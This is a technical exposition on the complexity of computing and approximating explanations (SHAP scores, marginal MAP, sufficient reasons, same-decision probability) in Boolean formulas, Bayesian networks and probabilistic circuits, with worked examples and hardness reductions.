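Fixing some variables of a DNF formula leaves another DNF formula, so every coalition value has an FPRAS under uniform inputs. Yet Arenas and colleagues prove that the SHAP scores have no FPRAS unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The difficulty is that SHAP scores depend on differences between coalition values. Suppose two coalition values are 1 and 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, and we know each to within 1%. The difference between our estimates can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.02, so we can't use it to estimate the true difference of 10⁻¹⁸. We would need a relative error r of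 about 10⁻¹⁸, and the running time of an FPRAS grows with 1/r.

The simplest proof takes a DNF formula G and adds a new variable y as a term of its own, so that F = G OR y. The instance has y = 1. When y joins a coalition S, the value rises to 1. Before that, F is false only if y = 0 and G is false, so the change is

1 − v(S) = 1/2 · Pr(G is false | x_S).

No change is negative, so the score of y is 0 exactly when G is true for every input. Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete, because it amounts to deciding whether its negation, a CNF formula, has no satisfying assignment. Any estimate with a relative error below 100% is 0 if and only if the score is 0, so it would show whether G is always true.

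For example, let G be x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR x₆₀, and let every feature of the instance be 1. G can be false only with the empty coalition, and the score of y is 1/(61 · 2⁶¹), or about 7 × 10⁻²¹. If we add a term that is true when all 60 variables are 0, the score becomes exactly 0. An additive approximation cannot distinguish the two formulas.

### Monotone formulas and cliques

This proof does not work for monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negations. Setting every variable to 0 makes such a formula false, so we already know that it is not always true. Arenas and colleagues still prove that the scores for these formulas cannot be approximated efficiently to within any fixed relative error below 100%, unless NP = RP. This holds even when each term has two variables and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

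The proof counts cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph that are all adjacent to one another. Give each of the n nodes a variable, and let the formula θ contain the term a AND b for every pair of nodes that are not adjacent. Then θ is false exactly when the nodes set to 1 form a clique. If c(S) is the number of cliques that contain all of S, the score of y in θ OR y at the all-ones instance is

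φ_y = 1/(2(n + 1)) · Σ_S [ 2^(−(n − |S|)) / C(n, |S|) ] · c(S).

In a graph with four nodes and a single edge between a and b, the cliques are the empty set, the four single nodes and {a, b}, so c(∅) = 6. The values of c(S) for single nodes sum to 6, and c({a, b}) = 1. The score is therefore 1/10 · (6/16 + 6/32 + 1/24) = 29/480.

It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. Counting cliques does not directly distinguish them, because many small cliques can outnumber the subsets of a large one. Arenas and colleagues therefore replace every node with r copies that are adjacent to one another and to all copies of the node's neighbours. Each clique of ℓ nodes becomes (2^r − 1)^ℓ cliques, one for each way of choosing at least one copy of every node, so the largest cliques in the original graph now contribute most of the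 count.

If the original graph has a clique of m nodes, the score is at least

2^(mr) / ( (nr + 1) · 2^(nr+1) ).

If its cliques have at most m/3 nodes, the score is at most

2^(2⌊m/3⌋r + n) / 2^(nr+1).

The proof sets r = n². With n = 10 and m = 6, the lower bound is about 2¹⁸⁰ times the upper bound, so even an estimate with a relative error of 99% would distinguish the cases. The result also holds for monotone CNF formulas with two variables per clause, because negating a function only reverses the signs of its scores, and swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the scores unchanged.

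### Ranking two features

Users often care only about which features matter most, but Arenas and colleagues prove that ranking features is not, in general, easier than computing their scores. Unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide which of two features scores higher in a monotone DNF formula with up to three variables per term, even under uniform inputs.

An algorithm for comparing scores could also approximate them. Let R_t be a graph with t isolated nodes and a clique of all the others. Its cliques are easy to count, so we know its score. Let H be a graph of the same size with at least two isolated nodes and an unknown score. We compare its score with those of R₂, R₃ and so on until we find the two neighbouring values it lies between. These differ by a factor of at most 8/3, so their midpoint approximates H's score with a relative error below 90%. The clique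 proof shows that even an approximation this crude is intractable, so comparing scores is intractable too.

To make each comparison a question about two features of one formula, the proof uses

(θ(R_t) AND x) OR (θ(H) AND y),

with x = y = 0 in the instance and all other features equal to 1. Here y scores higher than x exactly when H has the higher score of the two graphs. (The paper's closed formula for R_t omits the isolated nodes when it counts all cliques, and gives 23/480 instead of 29/480 for the four-node example. The proof still works with the correct value.)

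Estimates from random orders can still rank two features correctly if their scores differ by more than twice the additive error. Features whose scores are very close are hard to rank.

### Error bounds for practical estimators

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, replaces the average over orders with a regression. The Shapley scores are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits v over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. A coalition of size s has weight 1/(C(n, s) · s(n − s)) in this fit, and the coefficients must satisfy the efficiency identity. KernelSHAP fits the function to a sample of coalitions, so each coalition value helps estimate all n scores. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if v is linear, the estimates are exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine the coefficients.

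Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed the sampling to prove an error bound. Their method, Leverage SHAP, samples every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability. Up to a constant factor, it needs n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) coalition values. With probability 1 − δ, the sum of the scores' squared errors is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared scores.

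The number γ is large if v is far from linear or the scores are nearly equal, and it is undefined if they are all equal, as for the AND function. If coalition values lie between 0 and 1, the same proof gives an additive bound without γ. The squared errors then add up to at most 2ε(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is about 10.4ε for 100 features. In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP library.

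Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first bounds of this kind for KernelSHAP itself. The bounds limit the additive error of the whole list of scores, measured as a Euclidean distance. The required sample size grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas under Hoeffding's bound it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, if coalition values are bounded, ordinary sampling variance accounts for nearly all the error once the sample size reaches the order of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, or n log² n for Leverage SHAP.

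These bounds assume that we can query exact coalition values, which can be #P-hard to compute for conditional SHAP. They are consistent with the results on DNF formulas, because a tiny score can be wrong by many times its own size even when the total error is small. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a bounded relative error for every score is NP-hard in general, because telling a zero score from a nonzero one can amount to solving a satisfiability problem, as in the 3-SAT proof for baseline SHAP.

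An additive error bound implies a relative one if we know the score is not too small. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) uses this for Shapley values that measure how much each of I datasets contributes. Under its assumptions, a dataset's value is of order (log I)/I, so if an estimator's additive error shrinks faster than that, its relative error also goes to zero. The same approach would take exponentially many samples for the exponentially small scores in the clique proof.

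Some estimators perform well despite weaker guarantees. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP fits only the part of v that affects the scores. It had the best average rank among 11 methods on eight tasks, using about 100 coalition values per feature. Its guarantee is consistency, meaning its estimates become exact as the sample grows to include all 2ⁿ coalitions, but this guarantee does not limit the error for smaller samples.

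*Verified SHAP* computes guaranteed bounds on SHAP scores for neural networks. It divides the coalitions into blocks, finds a lower and an upper limit for the change within each block, and weights these limits by the block's total Shapley weight. The same method works for the naive Bayes example with two tests, where φ₀ = 31/90, or about 0.344. The changes range from 1/5 to 1/2, so a single block gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain the first test narrows the interval to between 0.267 and 0.417. Further splitting eventually gives the exact score, but in the worst case this takes exponentially many blocks.

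## Most probable explanations and sufficient reasons

Other explanations besides Shapley scores can also be harder to compute than the probabilities behind them. A doctor may ask which combination of diseases best explains a patient's symptoms, or which few test results are enough to settle a diagnosis. Evaluating one candidate can be quick, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of diseases or tests, and finding the best one can be NP-hard.

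### Maximizing over some variables and summing over others

The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most likely joint assignment to all unobserved variables, given the observed ones. Often only some of the unobserved variables are of interest. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, describes a patient with severe headaches, impaired memory and a clean brain scan. The doctor wants the most probable combination of metastatic cancer and Paget's disease, whatever the calcium level in the patient's blood, so we sum over the possible calcium levels. This second problem goes by the name marginal MAP (maximum a posteriori). With query variables Q, hidden variables H and evidence e, it asks for the q that attains

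max_q Σ_h Pr(q, h, e).

A common shortcut is to compute the MPE and keep only its values for the query variables. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, warn that the result is usually not the most likely assignment to those variables. Suppose a machine part is either sound or faulty, the load on the machine is either low or high, and the evidence leaves these probabilities:

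| | Low load | High load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Faulty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The MPE is a sound part under low load, even though the part is more likely to be faulty. Finding the part's more probable condition requires summing over the load before maximizing over the part, which gives max(0.40, 0.60) = 0.60. Maximizing over the part first gives 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, which is not the probability of either condition because it adds the probabilities of a sound part under low load and a faulty part under high load.

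The fixed order also makes the standard algorithm slower. Variable elimination removes one variable at a time by multiplying the tables that mention it, then summing or maximizing over it. For marginals and for the MPE, any order gives the right answer, so we can choose one that keeps the tables small. For marginal MAP, all the sums must come first. Park and Darwiche tested this on 100 random networks of 100 variables. With a free choice of order, the largest table had at most 2¹⁹ entries, or about half a million. With 25 query variables, the largest table averaged more than 2³¹ entries, or about two billion.

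### Polytrees

A polytree is a Bayesian network whose graph has no cycles even if we ignore the directions of the arrows. In a polytree, computing marginals takes linear time and the most probable explanation (MPE) is easy to find. Park and Darwiche prove that marginal MAP is nevertheless NP-complete on polytrees.

Their reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies more than k of the m clauses in a formula. The network picks a clause S₀ uniformly at random and sets each variable X₁, …, Xₙ by a fair coin flip. It then checks the variables one by one. S_i depends on S_{i−1} and X_i. It is 0 if one of the first i variables satisfies the chosen clause, and otherwise it passes on the clause's number. If we observe Sₙ = 0, then

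Pr(x, Sₙ = 0) = (number of clauses that x satisfies) / (m · 2ⁿ).

The most likely x is therefore the assignment that satisfies the most clauses. For the three-clause formula from the voting forest example, (1, 1, 1) satisfies all three clauses and has probability 3/24, while (0, 0, 0) satisfies two and has probability 2/24.

Computing this probability for a single x takes linear time, and the search over 2ⁿ assignments is the hard part. The two easy queries, the marginal and the MPE, don't help with that search. The marginal Pr(S₃ = 0) is 7/8 for any three clauses of this length, just as the forest that averages its trees has the same mean for any three such clauses. The MPE maximizes over the chosen clause as well as the assignment, and every pair of an assignment and a clause it satisfies has the same probability, 1/24.

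Marginal MAP is also hard to approximate. In the example, the best assignment is 3/2 times as likely as one that misses a clause. Combining q independent copies of the network raises this ratio to (3/2)^q, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 100 copies. Park and Darwiche prove that approximating marginal MAP on polytrees within a factor of 2^(n^ε) is NP-hard for every fixed ε below 1, where n is the size of the problem.

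In general Bayesian networks, evaluating even one candidate is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. Marginal MAP for these networks is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time with a subroutine that compares a probability with a threshold in a single step.

### Naive Bayes and hidden Markov models

The polytree proof needs variables with many values and nodes with two parents. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010), later published as *New Complexity Results for MAP in Bayesian Networks* (2011), proves that the problem stays hard on trees, where each node has at most one parent.

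One of these trees is naive Bayes, with the root summed out and the features as query variables. The reduction takes a formula with two literals per clause and gives the root two values for each clause. For the clause a OR b, one value makes a true and leaves b random, and the other makes a false and b true. No assignment fits both cases, and an extra feature equalizes their weights, so each satisfied clause adds the same amount to an assignment's probability.

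Marginal MAP over the features is hard only when the root can take many values. With a binary root it is easy, even though the Shapley score of such a root can be NP-hard to compute. Let λ be the root's probability of being 1 given the best assignment. Because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, each feature must take the value that maximizes the average of its log-probabilities given root values 1 and 0, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, each binary feature switches its value at most once, so with n features it is enough to try n + 1 assignments.

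The second tree has the shape of a hidden Markov model, and none of its variables has more than five values. The proof is a reduction from number partitioning. For numbers k₁, …, kₙ with total 2c, let t_i = 2^(−k_i/c). The hidden chain starts in state A, B or C with equal probability and never leaves C. The visible symbols y₁, …, yₙ are fair coin flips. At step i, a chain in A falls into C with probability 1 − t_i if y_i = 1, and a chain in B does so if y_i = 0. The probability of seeing y and ending in C is

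2^(−n) · [ 1 − (1/3) · ( Π_{i: y_i=1} t_i + Π_{i: y_i=0} t_i ) ].

The two products always multiply to 1/4, so their sum is smallest when both equal 1/2. This happens exactly when y splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. The largest probability is 1/12 (about 0.0833) for the list 1, 1, 2 and about 0.0822 for 1, 1, 4. Since the t_i are usually irrational, the proof rounds them to polynomially many digits.

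The two maxima differ by just over 1%, and for lists of long numbers the difference can be exponentially small, so a good approximation may still be possible. De Campos shows that if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits, an algorithm can find an assignment whose probability is at least 1/(1 + ε) times the maximum, in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. The algorithm works through the network and stores a short list of probabilities for each partial assignment, one for each state of the variables that connect the part already processed to the rest. It discards a partial assignment if another has probabilities at least as high in every entry, and it keeps only one of several whose entries are nearly equal.

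Trees of binary variables may be easier still. *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2020) reports experiments on such trees that suggest some special cases are tractable.

### Maximization in sum-product networks

A sum-product network is a probabilistic circuit whose product nodes multiply distributions over disjoint sets of variables and whose sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same variables. Computing a marginal takes time linear in the size of the network, but finding the most probable complete input is NP-hard, even though no variable is left to sum out.

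*Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) contains an example with two binary variables and a single sum node over three branches.

| Branch | Weight | Pr(X₁ = 1) | Pr(X₂ = 1) | Most likely input | Weight × its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | (0, 1) | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0, 0) | 0.240 |
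| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.216 |

The usual max-product algorithm replaces every sum with a maximum, so it returns (0, 0). But (0, 0) has a total probability of 0.35, while (1, 0) has a total probability of 0.40, because the first two branches add 0.184 to the 0.216 from the third.

Conaty and colleagues prove hardness by encoding the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, meaning the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two. Each node i gets a branch that sets x_i to 1 and its neighbours to 0, and leaves the other variables uniform. With suitable weights, the probability of an input is proportional to the number of branches that allow it. The nodes whose branches allow a given input always form an independent set, and the largest such set gives the most probable input. In the graph with edges a–b and b–c, the input (1, 0, 1) has probability 2/5, and the three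 inputs with a single 1 have probability 1/5 each. The weighted maximum of every branch is also 1/5, so max-product cannot distinguish the best input from the other three.

With only one sum node, max-product is off by at most a factor equal to the number of branches, because a sum is at most its largest term times the number of terms. Conaty and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor equal to this number raised to a fixed power below 1. With one more layer, the achievable factor becomes exponential.

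Maximization is easy in a deterministic sum-product network, where at most one branch of each sum node is nonzero for any complete input. *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (2016) proves that max-product is exact under this condition. A sum with at most one nonzero term equals its largest term, so every sum can be replaced by a maximum, and maxima can be reordered without changing the result.

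We could make the example deterministic by adding a variable Z that records the branch. Max-product would then correctly find the most probable combination of input and branch, which is (0, 0) with branch 2. But finding the most probable input alone requires summing over Z, so the original problem becomes a marginal MAP problem in the deterministic network.

Determinism is not enough to make marginal MAP tractable in general. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, describe a stronger condition for a given set Q of query variables. At every sum node that involves Q, fixing only the variables in Q must leave at most one nonzero branch. We can then maximize at these nodes and sum at all the others. However, a circuit that satisfies the condition for one choice of Q may not satisfy it for another, and converting an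 arbitrary circuit into one that does is intractable. Their solver instead computes an upper bound on the probability of any solution that uses a given edge, and deletes edges whose bound is below the probability of the best solution found so far.

Recent work also ties tractability to circuit structure. Peharz writes that different combinations of structural constraints make different inference routines tractable. Leland notes that circuits that meet the conditions for marginals and are also deterministic support complete maximization as well.

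### The smallest set of features that supports a prediction

A sufficient reason for a prediction on an input x is a set S of features such that every input that agrees with x on S receives the same prediction. Such sets are often large, so a weaker version allows exceptions. S is a δ-sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S are fixed to their values in x and the others are chosen uniformly at random.

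For a decision tree, checking a given S is easy. If the prediction is 1, the probability is the coalition value v(S) under uniform inputs, which we can compute by adding up the leaves. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for every fixed δ in (0, 1], no polynomial-time algorithm can take a decision tree and an instance and return a δ-sufficient reason with the fewest features, unless P = NP.

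They extend an earlier proof for δ = 1, and the extension requires several complicated constructions. The cases δ = 1 and δ = 1/2 have short proofs by reduction from the vertex cover problem, which asks for a smallest set of nodes that contains at least one end of every edge in a graph.

For δ = 1, each of the n nodes of a graph becomes a binary feature, and the instance is all ones. The tree reads the features in a fixed order, stopping if it finds two zeros. It outputs 0 if it finds two zeros whose nodes share an edge, and 1 otherwise. The tree has about n²/2 leaves. An input that agrees with the instance on S can reach the 0-leaf of an edge only if neither end of the edge is in S. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the vertex covers. In the graph a–b–c, for example, fixing b alone is enough.

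For δ = 1/2, we add a feature u and 2n + 1 features w₁, …, w₂ₙ₊₁, all equal to 1 in the instance. If u = 0, the new tree runs the old one. If u = 1, it outputs 1 only if every w is 1. When S is a vertex cover, the old tree always outputs 1, and u is 0 half the time, so the new tree outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2. Now suppose S has at most n features and does not contain a vertex cover.

- If u is not in S, the old tree outputs 0 with probability at least 2^(−n). At least n + 1 of the w's are free, so they are all 1 with probability at most 2^(−n−1). This is too little to make up the loss, and the total is below 1/2.
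- If u is in S, the output is 1 only if all the w's are 1, which is again very unlikely.

The smallest 1/2-sufficient reason is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

One could settle for a minimal reason, which contains no smaller reason. For δ = 1, we can find one easily by starting with all the features and repeatedly removing one as long as the rest are sufficient. For smaller δ this method can fail, because fixing more features can lower the probability. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features in which the output is 1 unless exactly two features are 1. At the instance (1, 1, 1), the probability of output 1 is 5/8 with no feature fixed, 1/2 with one or two fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. For δ = 5/8, the method stops at the full set because removing any single feature lowers the probability below δ, even though the empty set is sufficient. Arenas and colleagues prove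 that even a minimal reason is intractable to find when δ is part of the input.

A minimal reason is easy to find for monotone trees, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature changes from 0 to 1. If the prediction is 1, fixing a feature at 1 can't make that prediction less likely, and fixing one at 0 can't make it more likely, so removing features one at a time works again. Arenas and colleagues also show that both problems are tractable if every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, and that satisfiability solvers can handle practical instances.

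Approximately smallest reasons are also hard to find. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers two kinds of decision trees with n features. In the first kind, some set of at most n^ε features preserves the prediction with probability 1 − ε, while in the second, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it even with probability ε. No polynomial-time algorithm can always tell the two kinds apart, unless satisfiability can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, a slightly weaker bound than polynomial time. For example, if n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, some set of at most ten features preserves the prediction with 75% probability in the first kind, but no set of 9,989 features preserves it with even 25% probability in the second.

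### The same-decision probability

For a naive Bayes classifier, even checking one set can be hard. Suppose we treat a patient only if the probability of disease exceeds 1/2. The same-decision probability is the chance that we would make the same decision after seeing the results of all remaining tests. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with proving in 2014 that computing this probability is NP-hard in naive Bayes networks, and uses a similar argument based on number partitioning.

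The argument works with the lists from the earlier sections. Let the prior be 1/2, and let a positive result on test i multiply the odds of disease by 2^(k_i) and a negative result divide them by the same factor. This happens if the test is correct with probability 2^(k_i)/(1 + 2^(k_i)), whether or not the patient has the disease. After all the tests, the probability of disease exceeds 1/2 exactly when the numbers of the positive tests have a larger sum than those of the negative tests. By symmetry, the reverse is equally likely. Before any test we do not treat, so the same-decision probability is

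1/2 + (1/2) · Pr(the two sums are equal).

For 1, 1, 4 this is 1/2. For 1, 1, 2 it is 53/90, because the sums are equal with probability 8/45. Computing the posterior for one set of results takes a few multiplications, but adding up the probabilities of all the results that fall on one side of the threshold is difficult. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (2023) proves that a sum of the same kind, the probability that a random action has an expected return above a chosen level, is NP-hard to compute.

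This hardness proof does not need very uneven probabilities, unlike the one for the Shapley score of a binary root. We can divide all the exponents k_i by c without changing which side has the larger sum, round the resulting probabilities to polynomially many digits, and raise the threshold slightly above 1/2 so that rounding cannot turn a tie into a decision to treat. A threshold, unlike the smooth logistic function, separates sums that are extremely close. We can still estimate the same-decision probability to within a small additive error by sampling test results.

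*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) finds δ-sufficient reasons for naive Bayes classifiers in practice. It keeps three decimal places of the model's parameters and converts them to integers, so a table of possible sums, like the one for logistic regression, stays manageable. The method starts from an exact sufficient reason and removes features until no single feature can be removed, so it can miss smaller sets, as in the three-feature example. On two chess datasets, exact reasons had 12 features on average, more than most people can keep in mind. The experiments aimed for nine, seven or four features, and a threshold of δ = 0.95 gave short and highly precise explanations.

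## The general principle behind the gap

If inference is tractable, an algorithm can quickly answer any single query about the distribution, but an explanation combines exponentially many answers. A Shapley score averages over 2ⁿ coalitions, marginal MAP compares up to 2ⁿ candidates, and the same-decision probability sums over 2ⁿ sets of test results. We can compute the explanation efficiently when we can rewrite this combination as a few queries, or as one small computation such as a product of n factors or a left-to-right sweep.

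### The general form of a Shapley score

For a coalition S, let N(S) be the sum of F(z) · Pr(z) over all inputs z that agree with the instance on S, and let D(S) = Pr(x_S) be the probability of agreement. The conditional value of S is N(S)/D(S), so

φ_i = Σ_S w_i(S) · N(S) / D(S),

where w_i(S) is the signed Shapley weight, positive if S contains i and negative if it does not. We can also put the sum over inputs on the outside. If A(z) is the set of features on which z agrees with the instance, then z contributes to N(S) exactly when S ⊆ A(z). Hence

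φ_i = Σ_z F(z) · Pr(z) · K_i(z), with K_i(z) = Σ_{S ⊆ A(z)} w_i(S) / D(S).

The score is the mean of F after we multiply each input's probability by K_i(z), a factor that does not depend on F. For the AND of two uniform features, only the input (1, 1) contributes. The coalitions ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have D = 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and their signed weights for x₁ are −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. This gives K₁(1, 1) = −1/2 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 3/2, and the score is 1/4 · 3/2 = 3/8, as before.

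Three questions about this formula account for the cases in the earlier sections:

- *Mean test.* Is the mean of F under the distribution cheap to compute?
- *Division test.* Does 1/D(S) split into factors that fit the structure of F and the distribution?
- *Order test.* Can we exchange the outer operation (here a weighted sum over coalitions) with the inner sum over inputs?

### The mean of F

By the efficiency identity, a fast algorithm for all the conditional or interventional scores also gives E[F]. A class of functions that fails the mean test is therefore hard to explain, however simple D(S) is. (The identity is specific to Shapley weights, and Barceló and colleagues give an index that is easy to compute even when E[F] is not.)

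A function's mean can be easy to compute under one distribution but hard to compute once a feature is fixed. Let X₀ be a fair coin flip that is independent of the other features, and let F output 1 if x₀ equals G(x₁, …, xₙ) for some Boolean function G, and 0 otherwise. The mean of F is 1/2 for every G. But once we fix x₀ = 1, the mean of F becomes the mean of G, which can be #P-hard to compute.

The mean must be efficient to compute under every distribution that the rewriting uses. For independent features, these are the shifted product distributions. For interventional and baseline scores, they are the distributions we get by randomly overwriting features. Baseline SHAP for voting forests does not meet this condition, because the mean takes one evaluation at the reference input but is #P-hard to compute after random overwriting.

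### The division by D(S)

Under independence, naive Bayes and the empirical distribution, D(S) has the same general form:

D(S) = Σ_r c_r · Π_{i∈S} q_{r,i}.

The sum has one product for independent features, two for a naive Bayes distribution with a binary root (if S leaves the root open), and m for a table with m rows. In the table, c_r is 1/m, and the product for row r is 1 if that row agrees with the instance on S and 0 otherwise. In a Markov chain, D(S) is also a single product, with one factor for each pair of neighbouring fixed positions. When D(S) is a single product, its reciprocal is a product of reciprocals. Interventional scores have no division.

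With two products, the reciprocal can be as far from splitting as possible. One example uses a naive Bayes distribution with a prior of 1/2 and an even number n of tests, divided into two halves. We can build a table with one row for each coalition L of the first half, one column for each coalition R of the second, and 1/D(L ∪ R) in each cell. If a weighted automaton with d states computes 1/D(S) by reading one half and then the other, this table has rank at most d, because the automaton carries only d numbers from one half to the other.

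Let r_L and r_R be the products of the likelihood ratios in L and R. After we divide each row and each column by a constant, the entries become

1 / (r_L · r_R + 1) = (1/r_R) / (r_L + 1/r_R).

Apart from the factor 1/r_R, which again only rescales columns, this is a Cauchy matrix, like the one in the proof for training data. It is invertible if the r_L are all different and the r_R are all different. Using the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, ... as likelihood ratios guarantees this, because every coalition then has a different product. The rank is therefore 2^(n/2), so the automaton needs at least 1,024 states for 20 tests and more than a million for 40.

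This argument rules out one method, but it does not prove that the scores are hard to compute. These likelihood ratios are ordinary fractions, so the sum of waves from the naive Bayes section still computes the score of X₀ to polynomially many digits in polynomial time.

### The order of the operations

The second formula for φ_i is valid because the weighted sum over coalitions and the sum over inputs can be taken in either order. The Shapley weights are easy to handle because, apart from their sign, they depend only on the coalition's size, which a counter can track.

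We cannot swap the order of a maximum and a sum, as the example of the faulty machine part showed. The same is true of a threshold and a sum, which is the difficulty with voting forests and the same-decision probability.

The order of operations also matters for approximation. Adding positive numbers preserves relative accuracy, but subtracting them does not. As a result, the SHAP scores of DNF formulas have no FPRAS (unless NP = RP), even though every coalition value has one.

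### The cases side by side

For explanations other than Shapley scores, the second column refers to the value of one candidate, set or outcome.

| Explanation and setting | Mean of F | Division by D(S) | Outer operation | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP, independent features: decision trees, linear regression, deterministic decomposable circuits | cheap | one product | sum | polynomial |
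| Conditional SHAP, independent features: logistic regression, voting forests, DNF formulas | hard | one product | sum | #P-hard |
| Relative approximation of SHAP for DNF formulas, uniform inputs | cheap to approximate | one product | difference | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |
| Conditional SHAP, Markov chain: decision trees | cheap | product over neighbours | sum | polynomial |
| Conditional SHAP, Markov chain: deterministic decomposable circuits | hard | product over neighbours | sum | #P-hard |
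| Conditional SHAP, naive Bayes: F = x₀ | cheap | sum of two products | sum | #P-hard |
| Conditional SHAP, training table: F = x₀ | cheap | sum of m terms | sum | #P-hard |
| Conditional SHAP, hidden Markov model: decision trees | cheap | sum over hidden states | sum | #P-hard |
| Interventional SHAP, training table or hidden Markov model: decision trees | cheap | none | sum | polynomial |
| Baseline SHAP: voting forests | hard after overwriting | none | sum | NP-hard |
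| Asymmetric scores, naive Bayes: decision trees | cheap | one product once the root is fixed | sum | polynomial |
| Marginal MAP on polytrees | cheap | same for all candidates | maximum of sums | NP-complete |
| Most probable input, sum-product network | cheap | same for all candidates | maximum of sums | NP-hard |
| Most probable input, deterministic sum-product network | cheap | same for all candidates | maximum of maxima | polynomial |
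| Smallest δ-sufficient reason, decision tree | cheap | one product | smallest set above a threshold | NP-hard |
| Same-decision probability, naive Bayes | cheap | cancels in the comparison | sum of thresholds | NP-hard |

Every hard case in the table fails at least one of the tests. Naive Bayes and training tables fail only the division test, so interventional scores for the same decision trees are tractable to compute.

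### Composing operations on circuits

We can also write the Shapley score as a short sequence of operations on functions. To do this, we treat the coalition as an input, with n binary variables s₁, …, sₙ, where s_i = 1 if feature i is in the coalition. Then

φ_i = Σ_s w_i(s) · N(s) · ( 1/D(s) ).

This takes one reciprocal, two multiplications and one sum, in addition to the steps that produce N and D. Each of these operations may be easy for functions with a certain structure. The whole sequence is easy if each step's output still has the structure the next step needs.

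In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) studied this problem for more than a dozen ways of writing Boolean functions. They distinguish queries, which return information about a function, from transformations, which return a new function. They advise listing the queries and transformations an application needs, then choosing the most compact representation that supports them all.

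For deterministic decomposable circuits, conditioning preserves the structure. It replaces a variable with a constant, and the result is another deterministic decomposable circuit, whose satisfying assignments we can count. Forgetting a variable x does not preserve the structure. It produces the function that is true whenever some value of x makes the original true. Consider

(x AND a) OR ((NOT x) AND b).

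The two branches require different values of x, so they never overlap. Forgetting x leaves a OR b, and adding up its branches would count a = b = 1 twice.

Forgetting several variables can turn a circuit that allows efficient inference into an arbitrary DNF formula. To build such a circuit, we number the formula's terms, add variables that store a term's number, and make the circuit true if the term with that number is true. The circuit is deterministic and decomposable, but forgetting the added variables gives the original DNF formula, whose satisfying assignments are #P-hard to count.

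*A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) extends this analysis to circuits that compute numbers, covering sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials. Multiplication preserves structure if the two circuits are compatible, meaning that their product nodes divide the shared variables in the same way. Multiplication then takes time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes, and the result is compatible with both inputs. Without compatibility, multiplication is #P-hard.

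A function with one factor per feature is compatible with every decomposable circuit, because we can group its factors however we like. Under independence, both Pr(z) and 1/D(S) have this form, so they are compatible with any decomposable predictor. A Markov chain is not compatible with every circuit, which is why deterministic decomposable circuits can be hard to explain on Markov chains.

Taking a reciprocal is #P-hard in general, even for circuits that are compatible with themselves. Logistic regression shows why:

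σ(w₀ + Σ_i w_i x_i) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−w₀) · Π_i e^(−w_i x_i) ).

The denominator is a sum of two products, like D(S) under naive Bayes. If we could quickly turn its reciprocal into a decomposable circuit, one pass through the circuit would give the mean of the logistic regression, and hence the number of exact splits. Both hardness proofs based on number partitioning therefore involve taking the reciprocal of a sum of two products.

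Reciprocals are easy to compute for a deterministic circuit. At most one of A and B is nonzero in each sum A + B, so we can invert the sum by inverting the nonzero branch. This preserves the circuit's structure and takes linear time. The circuit for a naive Bayes distribution is deterministic, but when S does not contain X₀, computing D(S) requires summing over X₀, which makes both branches positive.

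Vergari and colleagues also explain that their list of operations is short because few continuous functions turn a sum or a product of inputs into a sum or a product of outputs. The only ones that do are linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials, and the list does not include thresholds.

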